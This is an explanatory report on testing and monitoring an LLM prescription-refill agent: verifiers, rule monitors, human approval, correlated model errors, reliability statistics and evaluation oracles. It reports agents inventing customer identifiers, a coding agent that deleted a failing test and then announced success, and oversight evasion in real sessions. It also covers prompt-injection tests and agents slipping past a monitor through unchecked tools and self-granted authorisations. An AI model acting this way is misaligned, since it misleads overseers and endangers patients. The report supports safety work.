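These agents hardly ever completed a task safely even without a verifier, mainly because they made up customer details instead of asking for them. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with different instructions, rather than code. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the action anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs. The agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier as without it. Sah and colleagues recommend checks in code that reject any identifier the agent didn't get from a trusted source.

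Dantas and colleagues grade the certainty of their main conclusions on a four-level scale borrowed from medicine. Seven of the nine get the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the conclusion from *The Verifier Tax*, the one about ProbGuard's early warnings, and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves perfect compliance in narrow settings. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

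Newer studies of checks in code found much smaller losses in task success, and sometimes a gain. Reddy and colleagues added four checks to the airline tasks, and GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs gave almost the same gain. Blocking forbidden actions helped because they would have spoiled the final result. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

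LeanGuard uses a larger set of 45 rules, with a mathematical proof that the program applies them as written. Five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without it and none with it. Their success rate was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when it only refused actions, and 70.9% when it also identified the broken rule and gave the model a hint. A monitor should therefore explain its refusals. In another test, Sankar and colleagues allowed the agents only to read data, and success on legitimate tasks dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%. Many of those tasks required changing data.

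The harm from blocking an action therefore depends mostly on whether the agent still has a permitted way to finish. The refill agent can always pass the case to a clinician. A mistaken refusal then takes a few minutes of the clinician's time, unless there are so many that urgent cases get lost among them.

The rules also need testing, because a proof like LeanGuard's doesn't help when a rule is wrong or missing. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, one check provided nearly all the benefit and was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that took only a few hours to turn each benchmark's policy into formal rules, but its developers later had to correct some rules and add missing ones.

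A monitor must also cover every route to a harmful action, which is hard when an agent can write and run programs. *ActPlane* (2026) places its rules in the operating system, where they also apply to programs the agent starts. It reports that, on 361 tasks, this prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. The rules can't prevent harm done through the content of a message, because the operating system can't distinguish a harmful sentence from a harmless one.

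### UpDoc: taking the decision away from the model

A maker can leave dangerous decisions to ordinary code instead of checking the model's decisions. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, appears to work this way. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes a language model that handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm that sets the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025. In June 2026 the company announced that the app was the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), from the law firm McGuireWoods.

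The FDA's clearance documents (K253281) confirm that the algorithm is fixed. According to the company's summary, published by the FDA (2025), a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method of adjustment. Patients can report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the software calculates the next dose solely from the clinician's protocol. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", and requires that planned updates keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

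Neither document mentions a language model. The records confirm a conversational front end with rule-based dosing behind it, but the claim that a language model runs the conversation comes from the company. The clearance was based on software, cybersecurity and usability testing, with no clinical trial.

This design removes the risk that a model invents a dose, but the algorithm still depends on the readings the software records from the conversation. If a patient says "one fifty" and the software records 115, the algorithm will calculate the correct dose for the wrong reading. The limit on dose changes reduces the harm from such an error, and a maker could also have the patient confirm each number on the screen.

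UpDoc's way of handling reported symptoms could help with R3. The app doesn't interpret symptoms itself. It follows the protocol for any symptom the protocol covers, and for any other symptom it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The refill agent's maker could likewise show every patient a short list of danger symptoms for their drug before a renewal. Code could then send every case with a ticked symptom to a clinician, however the model interprets the patient's message. Some patients will tick "none" without reading, so the maker would still have to measure how many danger symptoms the list misses.

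### Do people check what they approve?

The clinic could also require a clinician to approve every renewal. How well this works depends on how often the clinician notices a mistake, which a signature on each renewal doesn't show.

Coding agents provide the most data on approval, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this doesn't prove that users weren't checking, but a person who almost always answers "yes" has little reason to keep reading carefully. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared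 with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent generally instead of approving each step, which works better for code that they can restore than for a drug that a patient has already taken.

An experiment with doctors is closer to the refill agent's situation. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the group whose advice was correct, even though all the physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore the advice. The study is small and used written cases, but it shows that qualified people can miss errors they are supposed to catch.

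Rare errors are probably harder still to catch. If 1 renewal in 500 is wrong and a clinician approves 200 a day, she will see a wrong one about every two and a half days. The clinic can measure how many she catches by adding deliberately wrong renewals to her queue, with code that stops them from reaching a pharmacy. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons. This measurement is especially important if the maker relies on a pharmacist's check to justify a lower software class.

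The approval screen also affects what the clinician can notice. If it shows only the agent's summary, an error in the summary will mislead her. Code should fetch the drug, the dose, the active list and the patient's original message directly from their sources. As in LeanGuard, her approval should apply only once and to that exact renewal, so that the agent can't change the drug afterwards.

### Can a second model check the first?

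A second language model could read each message and look for danger symptoms that the first one missed. Suppose each model misses 1 danger message in 50. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same message only once in 2,500, which would meet R3's limit of 1 in 1,000.

In general, the probability that both miss a message is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

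The second factor equals the second model's ordinary miss rate only if the two models' errors are independent. If the second model misses 30% of the messages that the first one missed, both will miss about 1 message in 170, which is about six times the rate R3 allows.

Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million test cases.

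Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130. As many as eight failed at once. The students had worked separately, but parts of the problem were difficult for all of them. Redundant programs can still improve reliability, but a maker can't calculate the improvement by multiplying their failure rates.

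Language models seem to have the same problem, and they have more in common than the students did, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These were exam questions, so the 60% does not estimate how often a second model would miss the same danger symptom.

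The refill agent's maker therefore has to measure the second factor directly, by giving the second model the danger messages the first missed. If the first model rarely misses one, collecting enough of them will take a lot of work. An attacker can also deliberately create shared failures, because a message that misleads one model may mislead the other.

A different kind of check is more likely to fail in different cases. A symptom checklist works even when both models misread "a bit tired, probably the heat", as long as the patient ticks the right box. A plain word search for "faint" or "black stools" will miss many descriptions, but it will catch the obvious ones even if someone has manipulated the models. If any check raises an alarm, the case goes to a clinician. Adding a check can then only reduce missed symptoms, but it also gives clinicians more false alarms to read.

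## How many test runs support a reliability claim?

R3 requires the refill agent to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages that report danger symptoms. Its maker can use any mix of models, checklists and word searches, but must show that the finished product meets that limit. Suppose a tester sends a message about fainting and the agent passes the case to a clinician. The tester has learned very little, because an agent that misses half of all such messages would do the same half the time.

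### From a requirement to a number of runs

Let p be the agent's true miss rate, which nobody knows. The agent handles one danger message correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent messages in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker wants to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse, so it needs a test long enough that an agent that bad would rarely get through it without a miss. For 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

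(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the number of failure-free runs:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For R3, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.999) is −0.0010005. Dividing them gives 2,994.2, so the agent must handle 2,995 danger messages without a miss. At 99% confidence the number is 4,603. A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many runs. At 95% confidence, a limit of 1 in 100 needs 299 runs, and 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956. Engineers often use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n runs without a failure.

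Under the exact formula, a single passing run shows with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 95% of the time. The maker's traceability table recorded no violation of R2 in 200 runs, which supports a violation rate below about 1.5%. That alone would be weak evidence of compliance with R2, but the submission tool also refuses any renewal without a clear check.

The 95% means that an agent that violates R3 has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of meeting R3, because that also depends on how reliable the agent was likely to be, given what was known before the test.

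A test that allows no misses can fail good agents as well as bad ones. An agent that misses 1 message in 5,000 has one-fifth the miss rate R3 allows, yet it would fail the 2,995-message test almost half the time. The maker can allow a few misses if it runs a longer test.

| Misses allowed | Danger messages needed for R3 at 95% confidence | Chance that an agent with a miss rate of 1 in 5,000 passes |
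|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 87% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% |

The maker has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for no misses, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,740 messages, hoping for no more. An agent with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, with a combined probability of nearly 8%, so the real confidence is about 92%.

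The upper confidence bound on the true miss rate, not just the observed rate, has to be below the limit. Three misses in 5,000 messages is an observed rate of 0.6 per 1,000, which is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.6 per 1,000, so the result doesn't support R3.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent, the test messages resemble the ones patients will send, and the configuration stays the same throughout. It also assumes every pass or fail verdict is correct, which is a separate problem for open-ended runs.

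Test runs can easily lose their independence by accident. Clinicians have to label each test message, which is slow, while repeating a run is quick. A maker might therefore collect 100 danger messages and run each one 30 times. Suppose the agent always misses one kind of message, such as reports of black stools that the patient blames on iron tablets, and that this kind makes up 1% of danger messages. The agent's miss rate is then ten times what R3 allows. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 messages is of that kind, in which case the maker would see 3,000 successes in 3,000 runs. With 3,000 different messages, the chance that none is of that kind is practically zero.

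Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs. If the maker runs each message m times, for N runs in total, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same message. If repeated runs are no more alike than runs of different messages, ρ is 0 and all 3,000 count. If every message either always passes or always fails, ρ is 1 and only 100 count. Even at ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth 194. Repeats are useful for finding out whether a known failure happens always or occasionally, but new messages add more to a claim about the failure rate.

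The test messages must also have the same mix as the messages the agent will receive in use. Suppose 1 danger message in 20 comes from a relative writing for the patient, and the agent misses 1 in 10 of those. Those misses alone produce a miss rate of 1 in 200, and a test set made up only of patients' own messages would not reveal it. An overall miss rate can also hide a much higher rate for one medicine. If the 2,995 messages cover 40 medicines evenly, each medicine gets about 75. With no misses, the maker can claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for the whole mix, but only below about 4% for any one medicine. To show R3 for each medicine separately, the maker would need almost 120,000 messages. The formula isn't useful for predicting misses under attack, because attackers don't draw their messages from the usual mix.

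Keeping the configuration fixed means an engineer can't respond to a failure in the most natural way, by changing the prompt. If the agent misses message 1,800 and the engineer rewords the prompt, the first 1,799 successes will have come from a different configuration. The engineer can't rerun the same messages either, because the new prompt was written with one of them in mind. How much of the old evidence still counts after a change is a separate question.

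Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents satisfy such conditions. Classical reliability engineering requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and bounded operating conditions to produce a reliability figure, and they argue that language-model agents lack all three. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed at design time, and its environment keeps changing. They therefore measure aspects of behaviour, such as consistency, and don't claim to estimate the probability of failure in use.

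This is convincing for a general assistant, but the refill agent's maker can supply much of what is missing. Clinicians define what counts as a danger symptom for each drug, the clinics' past messages show what patients write, and the intended use limits the conditions. The maker could then claim with 95% confidence that configuration 7 misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 danger messages from adults who write in English about these 40 medicines. The number would mean little if the claim didn't specify the configuration and the patients.

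Counting misses also gives a missed report of mild dizziness the same weight as a missed report of internal bleeding. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The maker may therefore want a stricter limit, and a separate test, for the most dangerous symptoms.

### pass@k and pass^k

Published tests of agents rarely give confidence bounds. Those that repeat runs at all usually report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, or pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues and pass^k to τ-bench, the 2024 set of simulated customer-service tasks.

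pass@k makes sense when somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function and use the one that passes the tests. The refill agent gets no such selection, because a pharmacy acts on the first renewal it receives. For agents like this, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

Both measures start from each task's own success rate, s:

- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ over all tasks.
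- pass^k is the average of sᵏ over all tasks.

The order matters: as *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, sets out, the calculation comes first for each task and the averaging afterwards. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and 0.9 to the eighth power is 43%. But pass^8 is

½ × 1⁸ + ½ × 0.8⁸ = 0.5 + 0.084 = 58%

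The agent never fails the easy half of the tasks. All its failures fall on the hard half, where a second failure on the same task doesn't lower the score further. The 43% would be right if the agent succeeded 90% of the time at every task. For the same average success rate, pass^k is higher when failures are concentrated in a few tasks. For example, an agent that always succeeds at 90% of tasks and never at the rest has a pass^k of 90% for any k.

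The 43% might still matter more to a clinic. It is the chance, 0.9⁸, that the agent correctly handles eight different requests drawn at random from the same mix, each from a different patient. By contrast, pass^8 is the chance that the agent handles one patient's request correctly eight times, which no clinic needs it to do. So pass^k measures consistency, and a maker who reads it as the chance of a day without errors will be too optimistic.

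If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. With 4 successes in 5 runs, there are 10 ways to choose two runs, and 6 of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but when there are few runs, this method gives estimates that are slightly too high on average.

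### How consistent are current agents?

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the new banking domain in the τ-bench family. An agent serves a simulated customer and has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules and for some tools that appear nowhere else. The average task needs more than nine tool calls, and the agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. *E-Bench* (2026) also requires exact changes, in tasks modelled on real software products, and runs each task three times.

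| Test | Model | Average success | Success in every run | Average raised to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, agent searches the documents | GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 13.4% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, agent receives the right documents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 26.8% (k = 4) | 2.5% |
| *E-Bench* | Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% (k = 3) | 40.2% |

The last column shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard. The real figures are far higher, so these agents are dependable on some tasks, usually fail on others, and are inconsistent on many others. In *E-Bench*, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%, so its results were mixed on 29% of tasks. For GPT-5.5, the share was 25%.

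Average scores on the banking tasks have since about doubled. In early December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis may have set up the test differently, and it doesn't report pass^k, so these scores don't show whether consistency has doubled too. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, notes in its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, that some models with lower scores are much more consistent across repeated trials.

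The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, covers models released over 24 months, up to mid-2026. It reports that accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench's airline tasks and barely on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing and handling files. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

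GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, it completed 62.8% with an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. A task gets a consistency score of 1 only if all five of its runs agree, so an average of 0.60 means that at least 40% of the GAIA tasks had mixed results.

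Reliability, as Princeton measures it, has not improved as fast as accuracy. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. In the GAIA results, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have a consistency of 0.84, even though the second is far more useful. Robustness, which makes up another third of the overall score, was already close to its maximum for most models and had little room to rise. pass^k would show more of the progress because it counts only success.

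The evidence is also narrow. The airline results rest on 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, and Rabanser and colleagues tried one agent design per benchmark. The consistency figures in the first preprint are unsound because the formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. The group has since corrected the formula. Stronger models have come out since those the group tested, and they may do better.

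The refill agent's maker shouldn't rely on the model's own confidence to decide which cases go to a clinician. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but good calibration isn't enough to identify failures. A model that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are the same for successes and failures.

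None of these benchmarks has enough tasks to demonstrate the rates in R3. Completing all 26 airline tasks would show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's failure rate is below about 11%, and completing all 165 GAIA tasks would show that it is below about 1.8%. A perfect score on a public benchmark can help a maker choose a model, but it can't replace a test on the clinic's own messages.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

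R3's limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest compared with aviation, where the target for the worst failures can be below one in a billion per hour of flight. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers running in parallel about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and ruled out the obvious workarounds. Engineers who fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate would still have to wait for failures that occur once in a billion hours to follow the rate down that far. Running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates works only if the programs fail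 independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment had given good reason to doubt that they do, and showing independence at such low rates takes as much testing as the original problem.

Agents can be tested faster than autopilots because a maker can run thousands of copies at once, and a test doesn't have to last as long as a flight. The 3 million runs needed to show a miss rate below 1 in a million might take only days. Collecting and labelling the messages for those runs would take much longer. A clinic that receives 400 danger messages a year would need about 7,500 years to collect them, and a clinician who spent one minute labelling each would need nearly 30 working years. A language model could write the messages instead, but the test would then measure how the agent handles that model's messages, which may differ from what real patients write.

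Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a rational person should believe after a long test without failures. If that person had no idea of the failure rate beforehand, the answer is roughly that the system has an even chance of surviving another period as long as the test. The same calculation works for messages. Someone who starts out thinking every miss rate equally likely, and then sees n correct results, should give the next m messages a probability of

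(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

of all going well. After 2,995 successes, the chance of another 2,995 without a miss is almost exactly one half. A network of 1,000 clinics would receive that many danger messages in about three days.

A person can therefore be confident about a period a thousand times longer than the test only if they were nearly that confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as a good development process, a sound design or the record of similar products, could supply this confidence. They found that such evidence helps, but even in combination it is not enough to support the extreme figures. They advised accepting this limit and accounting for it in engineering practice. For the refill agent, that means using something other than the model to meet any requirement that needs a one-in-a-million guarantee.

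### What prior evidence and long use can add

At more modest rates, prior evidence can substantially reduce the testing needed. In the calculation above, a maker with no prior evidence needs almost the same number of runs as the original formula gives. If it can justify treating earlier evidence as equal to 2,000 failure-free messages, it needs only about 1,000 more. Justifying this is hard. Results from the same agent at other clinics, with the same configuration and similar patients, might count nearly in full. A good record from an older version of the model, or the supplier's assurance that the new one is better, counts for much less, and nobody has a formula for how much.

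Ordinary code offers better prior evidence than a language model does. Engineers who have reviewed the drug-code comparison behind R1 and tested it at its boundaries don't need thousands of runs to believe that it will work on the next drug. Nobody can review a language model this way, so R3 depends much more on the number of test runs.

Long use in clinics provides more runs than testing could. With 1,000 clinics, the agent would handle about 400,000 danger messages a year. A year without a miss would support a miss rate below about 1 in 130,000, but only if somebody would have noticed each miss. A patient who faints again may go to a hospital, and the clinic may never connect this with her message. If clinics notice only one miss in ten, the same record supports a rate below 1 in 13,000. To check for unnoticed misses, the maker would have to audit a random sample of the messages the agent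 treated as routine. The configuration would also have to stay the same all year, which is unlikely if the maker rents its model.

The maker can gather some of this evidence before any patient depends on the agent. During a trial period, clinicians read every message as usual while the agent processes the same messages and the maker only logs its decisions. Ten clinics would collect 2,995 danger messages in about nine months. These would be better evidence than messages written by testers because they would be real and occur in their natural proportions. A thousand clinics would collect enough in three days, but a sample from three days in July would miss flu season, so the maker would still do better to spread the sample over a year.

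## How can a test judge an open-ended run?

A count of passes and failures is only as good as the test oracle, which is whatever determines whether a run passed. A list of correct answers is enough for a calculator, but an agent's runs seldom have a single correct answer. Suppose Maria Santos asks for her blood pressure tablets. In one run, the refill agent reads her medication list, runs the allergy and interaction check and submits the renewal. In another, it first reads the note from her last visit, then does the same. In a third, it refers the case to a clinician because the note mentions a possible change of dose. A clinician might accept all three, so a test that requires one exact sequence would fail good runs.

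A correct result can also hide an unsafe step. In a fourth run, the agent might skip a hospital letter that arrived yesterday. The renewal would be right only because the letter happened to contain nothing about her tablets.

The agent's own account of a run is a poor oracle too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one, a developer asked the agent to convert a set of tests. The agent deleted a failing test and then announced "Integration Tests Converted". Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of evading oversight in about 2%.

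### Five oracles compared

| Oracle | What it can decide for the refill agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | Whether the pharmacy received the right drug and dose, and nothing else changed | A right result reached by luck or by a forbidden route |
| Rules applied to the recorded run | Whether a clear check came before every submission (R2) | Harm that no rule describes |
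| Expert rubric | Whether the agent's summary for the clinician includes every symptom in the message | Anything the rubric doesn't ask about |
| Panel of professionals | Whether "a bit tired, probably the heat" needed a clinician | Mistakes that the professionals share |
| Language model as judge | Whether each of 10,000 summaries is accurate | Whatever the model misreads |

Final-state checks and rules are ordinary programs. They use almost no compute and return the same result every time, so the maker should use them wherever it can.

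Rules work best when applied to the whole run. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from military medical evacuation. An agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible by itself, but the free text of the amended list mentions ammunition, and an aircraft that carries ammunition may not display the medical marking. To catch this, a checker has to track the marking and the aircraft's location and read the free text. In tests with nine attacks of various kinds and nine legitimate runs, a checker that looked at one call at a time missed six of the attacks and refused three of the legitimate runs.

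The rule checker needs testing too. Kekatos and colleagues compared theirs with MonPoly, an independent program that checks rules about order and time. On 18 recorded runs, both reported violations at the same six moments. A further comparison with a program called DejaVu exposed an error in how the researchers had exported their data.

A rubric is a list of questions that experts write before they see the runs. Two clinicians should score some of the same runs separately. A question they often disagree on is too vague and needs rewriting. The maker shouldn't average the answers into one score, because a clear, polite and well-organised summary that leaves out the fainting could still get nine points out of ten.

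Some cases have no agreed answer, however good the rubric. The maker could give 200 such messages to five clinicians, who decide without seeing the agent's decision or each other's. If all five would escalate and the agent renewed, the run fails. If three would renew and two would escalate, either decision is acceptable. The maker can also check whether the agent disagrees with the panel more often than a typical clinician disagrees with the others. Matching the panel shows that the agent is about as good as ordinary practice. That may not be good enough, because a mistake the agent makes repeatedly would affect every clinic rather than just one.

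### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, lets a tester find bugs without knowing the correct output. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the outputs relate as they should. For example, sin(x) equals sin(π − x), so a program that gives clearly different results for sin(1.234) and sin(π − 1.234) has a bug.

The refill agent's maker could use two such tests:

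- M1: Reword a patient's message without changing the medicine or the symptoms. The agent should take the same action, with the same drug and dose.
- M2: Add "I've felt faint since last month" to a request for blood pressure tablets. The agent should pass the case to a clinician, whatever it did with the original message.

Because the agent can act differently on the same input, the maker has to run each version of the message several times. Suppose the agent renews in all 20 runs of the original message, but in the reworded one it renews in 14 of 20 runs and escalates in the other six. If the wording made no difference, all six escalations would occur in the reworded runs only about 1% of the time, so the maker has good reason to investigate.

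Neither M1 nor M2 requires a clinician to judge the original message, so the maker can run both on thousands of old, unlabelled messages. But an agent that escalated every message would pass both. Somebody also has to check the program's rewording, because replacing "faint" with "tired" changes the symptom.

### Simulation and generated scenarios

A simulator lets the maker create situations that would be unethical to try on patients, such as a severe allergy that appears in the record halfway through a run. The simulator also records everything that happens, so the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's report.

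Kekatos and colleagues built a simulated world for their evacuation agent. The world contains landing zones, threats, the computers that hold casualty records, the channels between them, and a log of who authorised what. Their rules cover where things may go, in what order and how quickly the agent must act, and what free text means. A monitor first tries each tool call on a copy of the world and carries it out only if the call breaks no rule.

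The researchers wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate runs by hand. With all the rules in force and the stricter of two blocking policies, no attack succeeded and the monitor refused no legitimate run. But zero successes in nine attacks is compatible with a true success rate of almost 30%, so they wrote a generator that varied the attacks in seven families, changing distances, timings, wording and the position of harmless steps. Each legitimate run differed from an attack only in the detail that made the attack a violation. In 400 generated runs, the monitor again stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate run, which puts both error rates below about 2% for these families.

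The generator had earlier exposed a bug in the monitor, which looked up an authorisation under one name when the agent opened a channel and under another when the agent sent a record directly. The hand-written attack contained no authorisation, so both lookups failed and the mismatch had no effect. The generated legitimate runs did contain one, and the monitor refused all 33. The researchers' explanation is that "a designed suite tests the properties the designer had in mind".

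Next they let a planning program choose its own actions in 400 episodes. Its goal was to evacuate an urgent casualty as fast as possible, and it had information about its tools but not about the rules on who may receive medical records.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

An oracle that checked only whether the record arrived would have given the unmonitored planner a perfect score. The monitor blocked at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner found a permitted alternative. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so the planner was correct to abandon the delivery, but the oracle would have marked it down for doing so.

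The planner was a fixed program, which makes the comparison clean but gives little evidence about language models. The researchers also tried a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 episodes in each condition. Under prompt injection, it reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The researchers designed the attacks against their own rules, so an unfamiliar kind of attack could succeed more often.

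Attacks on the monitor itself revealed more faults. Three tools could place a record without passing the location check, and the agent could grant itself an authorisation that a human was supposed to give. The researchers had found each of the three unchecked tools by a separate accident, so they added a test that tries every record-placing tool on a forbidden destination. The refill agent's maker could run the same kind of test on every tool that can reach a pharmacy.

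The test software had faults too, and some of them spoiled episodes without producing an error message. A maker can guard against this by planting a known violation in every batch and checking that the oracle reports it.

For the refill agent, a generator could vary the medicine, the allergies, the date a hospital stopped a drug, who is writing, how they describe a symptom and when the pharmacy's system times out. An adversarial generator also keeps the scenarios that came closest to failure and alters them again. This is a good way to find failures, but because the generator picks scenarios for their difficulty, the share that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in clinics.

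### A model judge as a measuring instrument

When the refill agent escalates a case, it writes a summary for the clinician. Suppose the maker has 10,000 of these summaries and wants to know how many are misleading. Clinicians can't read them all, so a language model compares each one with the patient's message and record and flags those that appear misleading. The model will miss some misleading summaries and flag some that are fine, so the maker has to measure how often it makes each error before using the share it flags.

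To do this, clinicians label a calibration set of summaries, and the maker compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. Sensitivity is the share of misleading summaries that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of accurate summaries that it leaves alone. The flagged summaries are the misleading ones it catches plus the accurate ones it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

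Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for model judges.

Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 summaries (3%) as misleading, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate of misleading summaries is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. That is about 114 summaries, of which the judge flags 102. The other 198 flags, two-thirds of the total, are false alarms.

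The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the 98% comes from 200 accurate summaries with 4 false alarms, the judge's real false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. If it is 0.5%, the true rate would be about 2.8%. If it is 3%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and the true rate would be zero. With 2,000 accurate summaries and 40 false alarms, the range for the true rate narrows to roughly 0.3% to 1.8%.

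A weak judge makes the correction useless. If sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the corrected rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and describes an alternative, PPI++. PPI++ starts from the rate experts found in the calibration set and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's flagged rates on the test and calibration sets.

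It is often simpler to have clinicians read all 300 flagged summaries. They would confirm about 102, and dividing that by the 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of about 113. The estimate no longer depends on specificity, and the clinicians read 300 summaries instead of 10,000.

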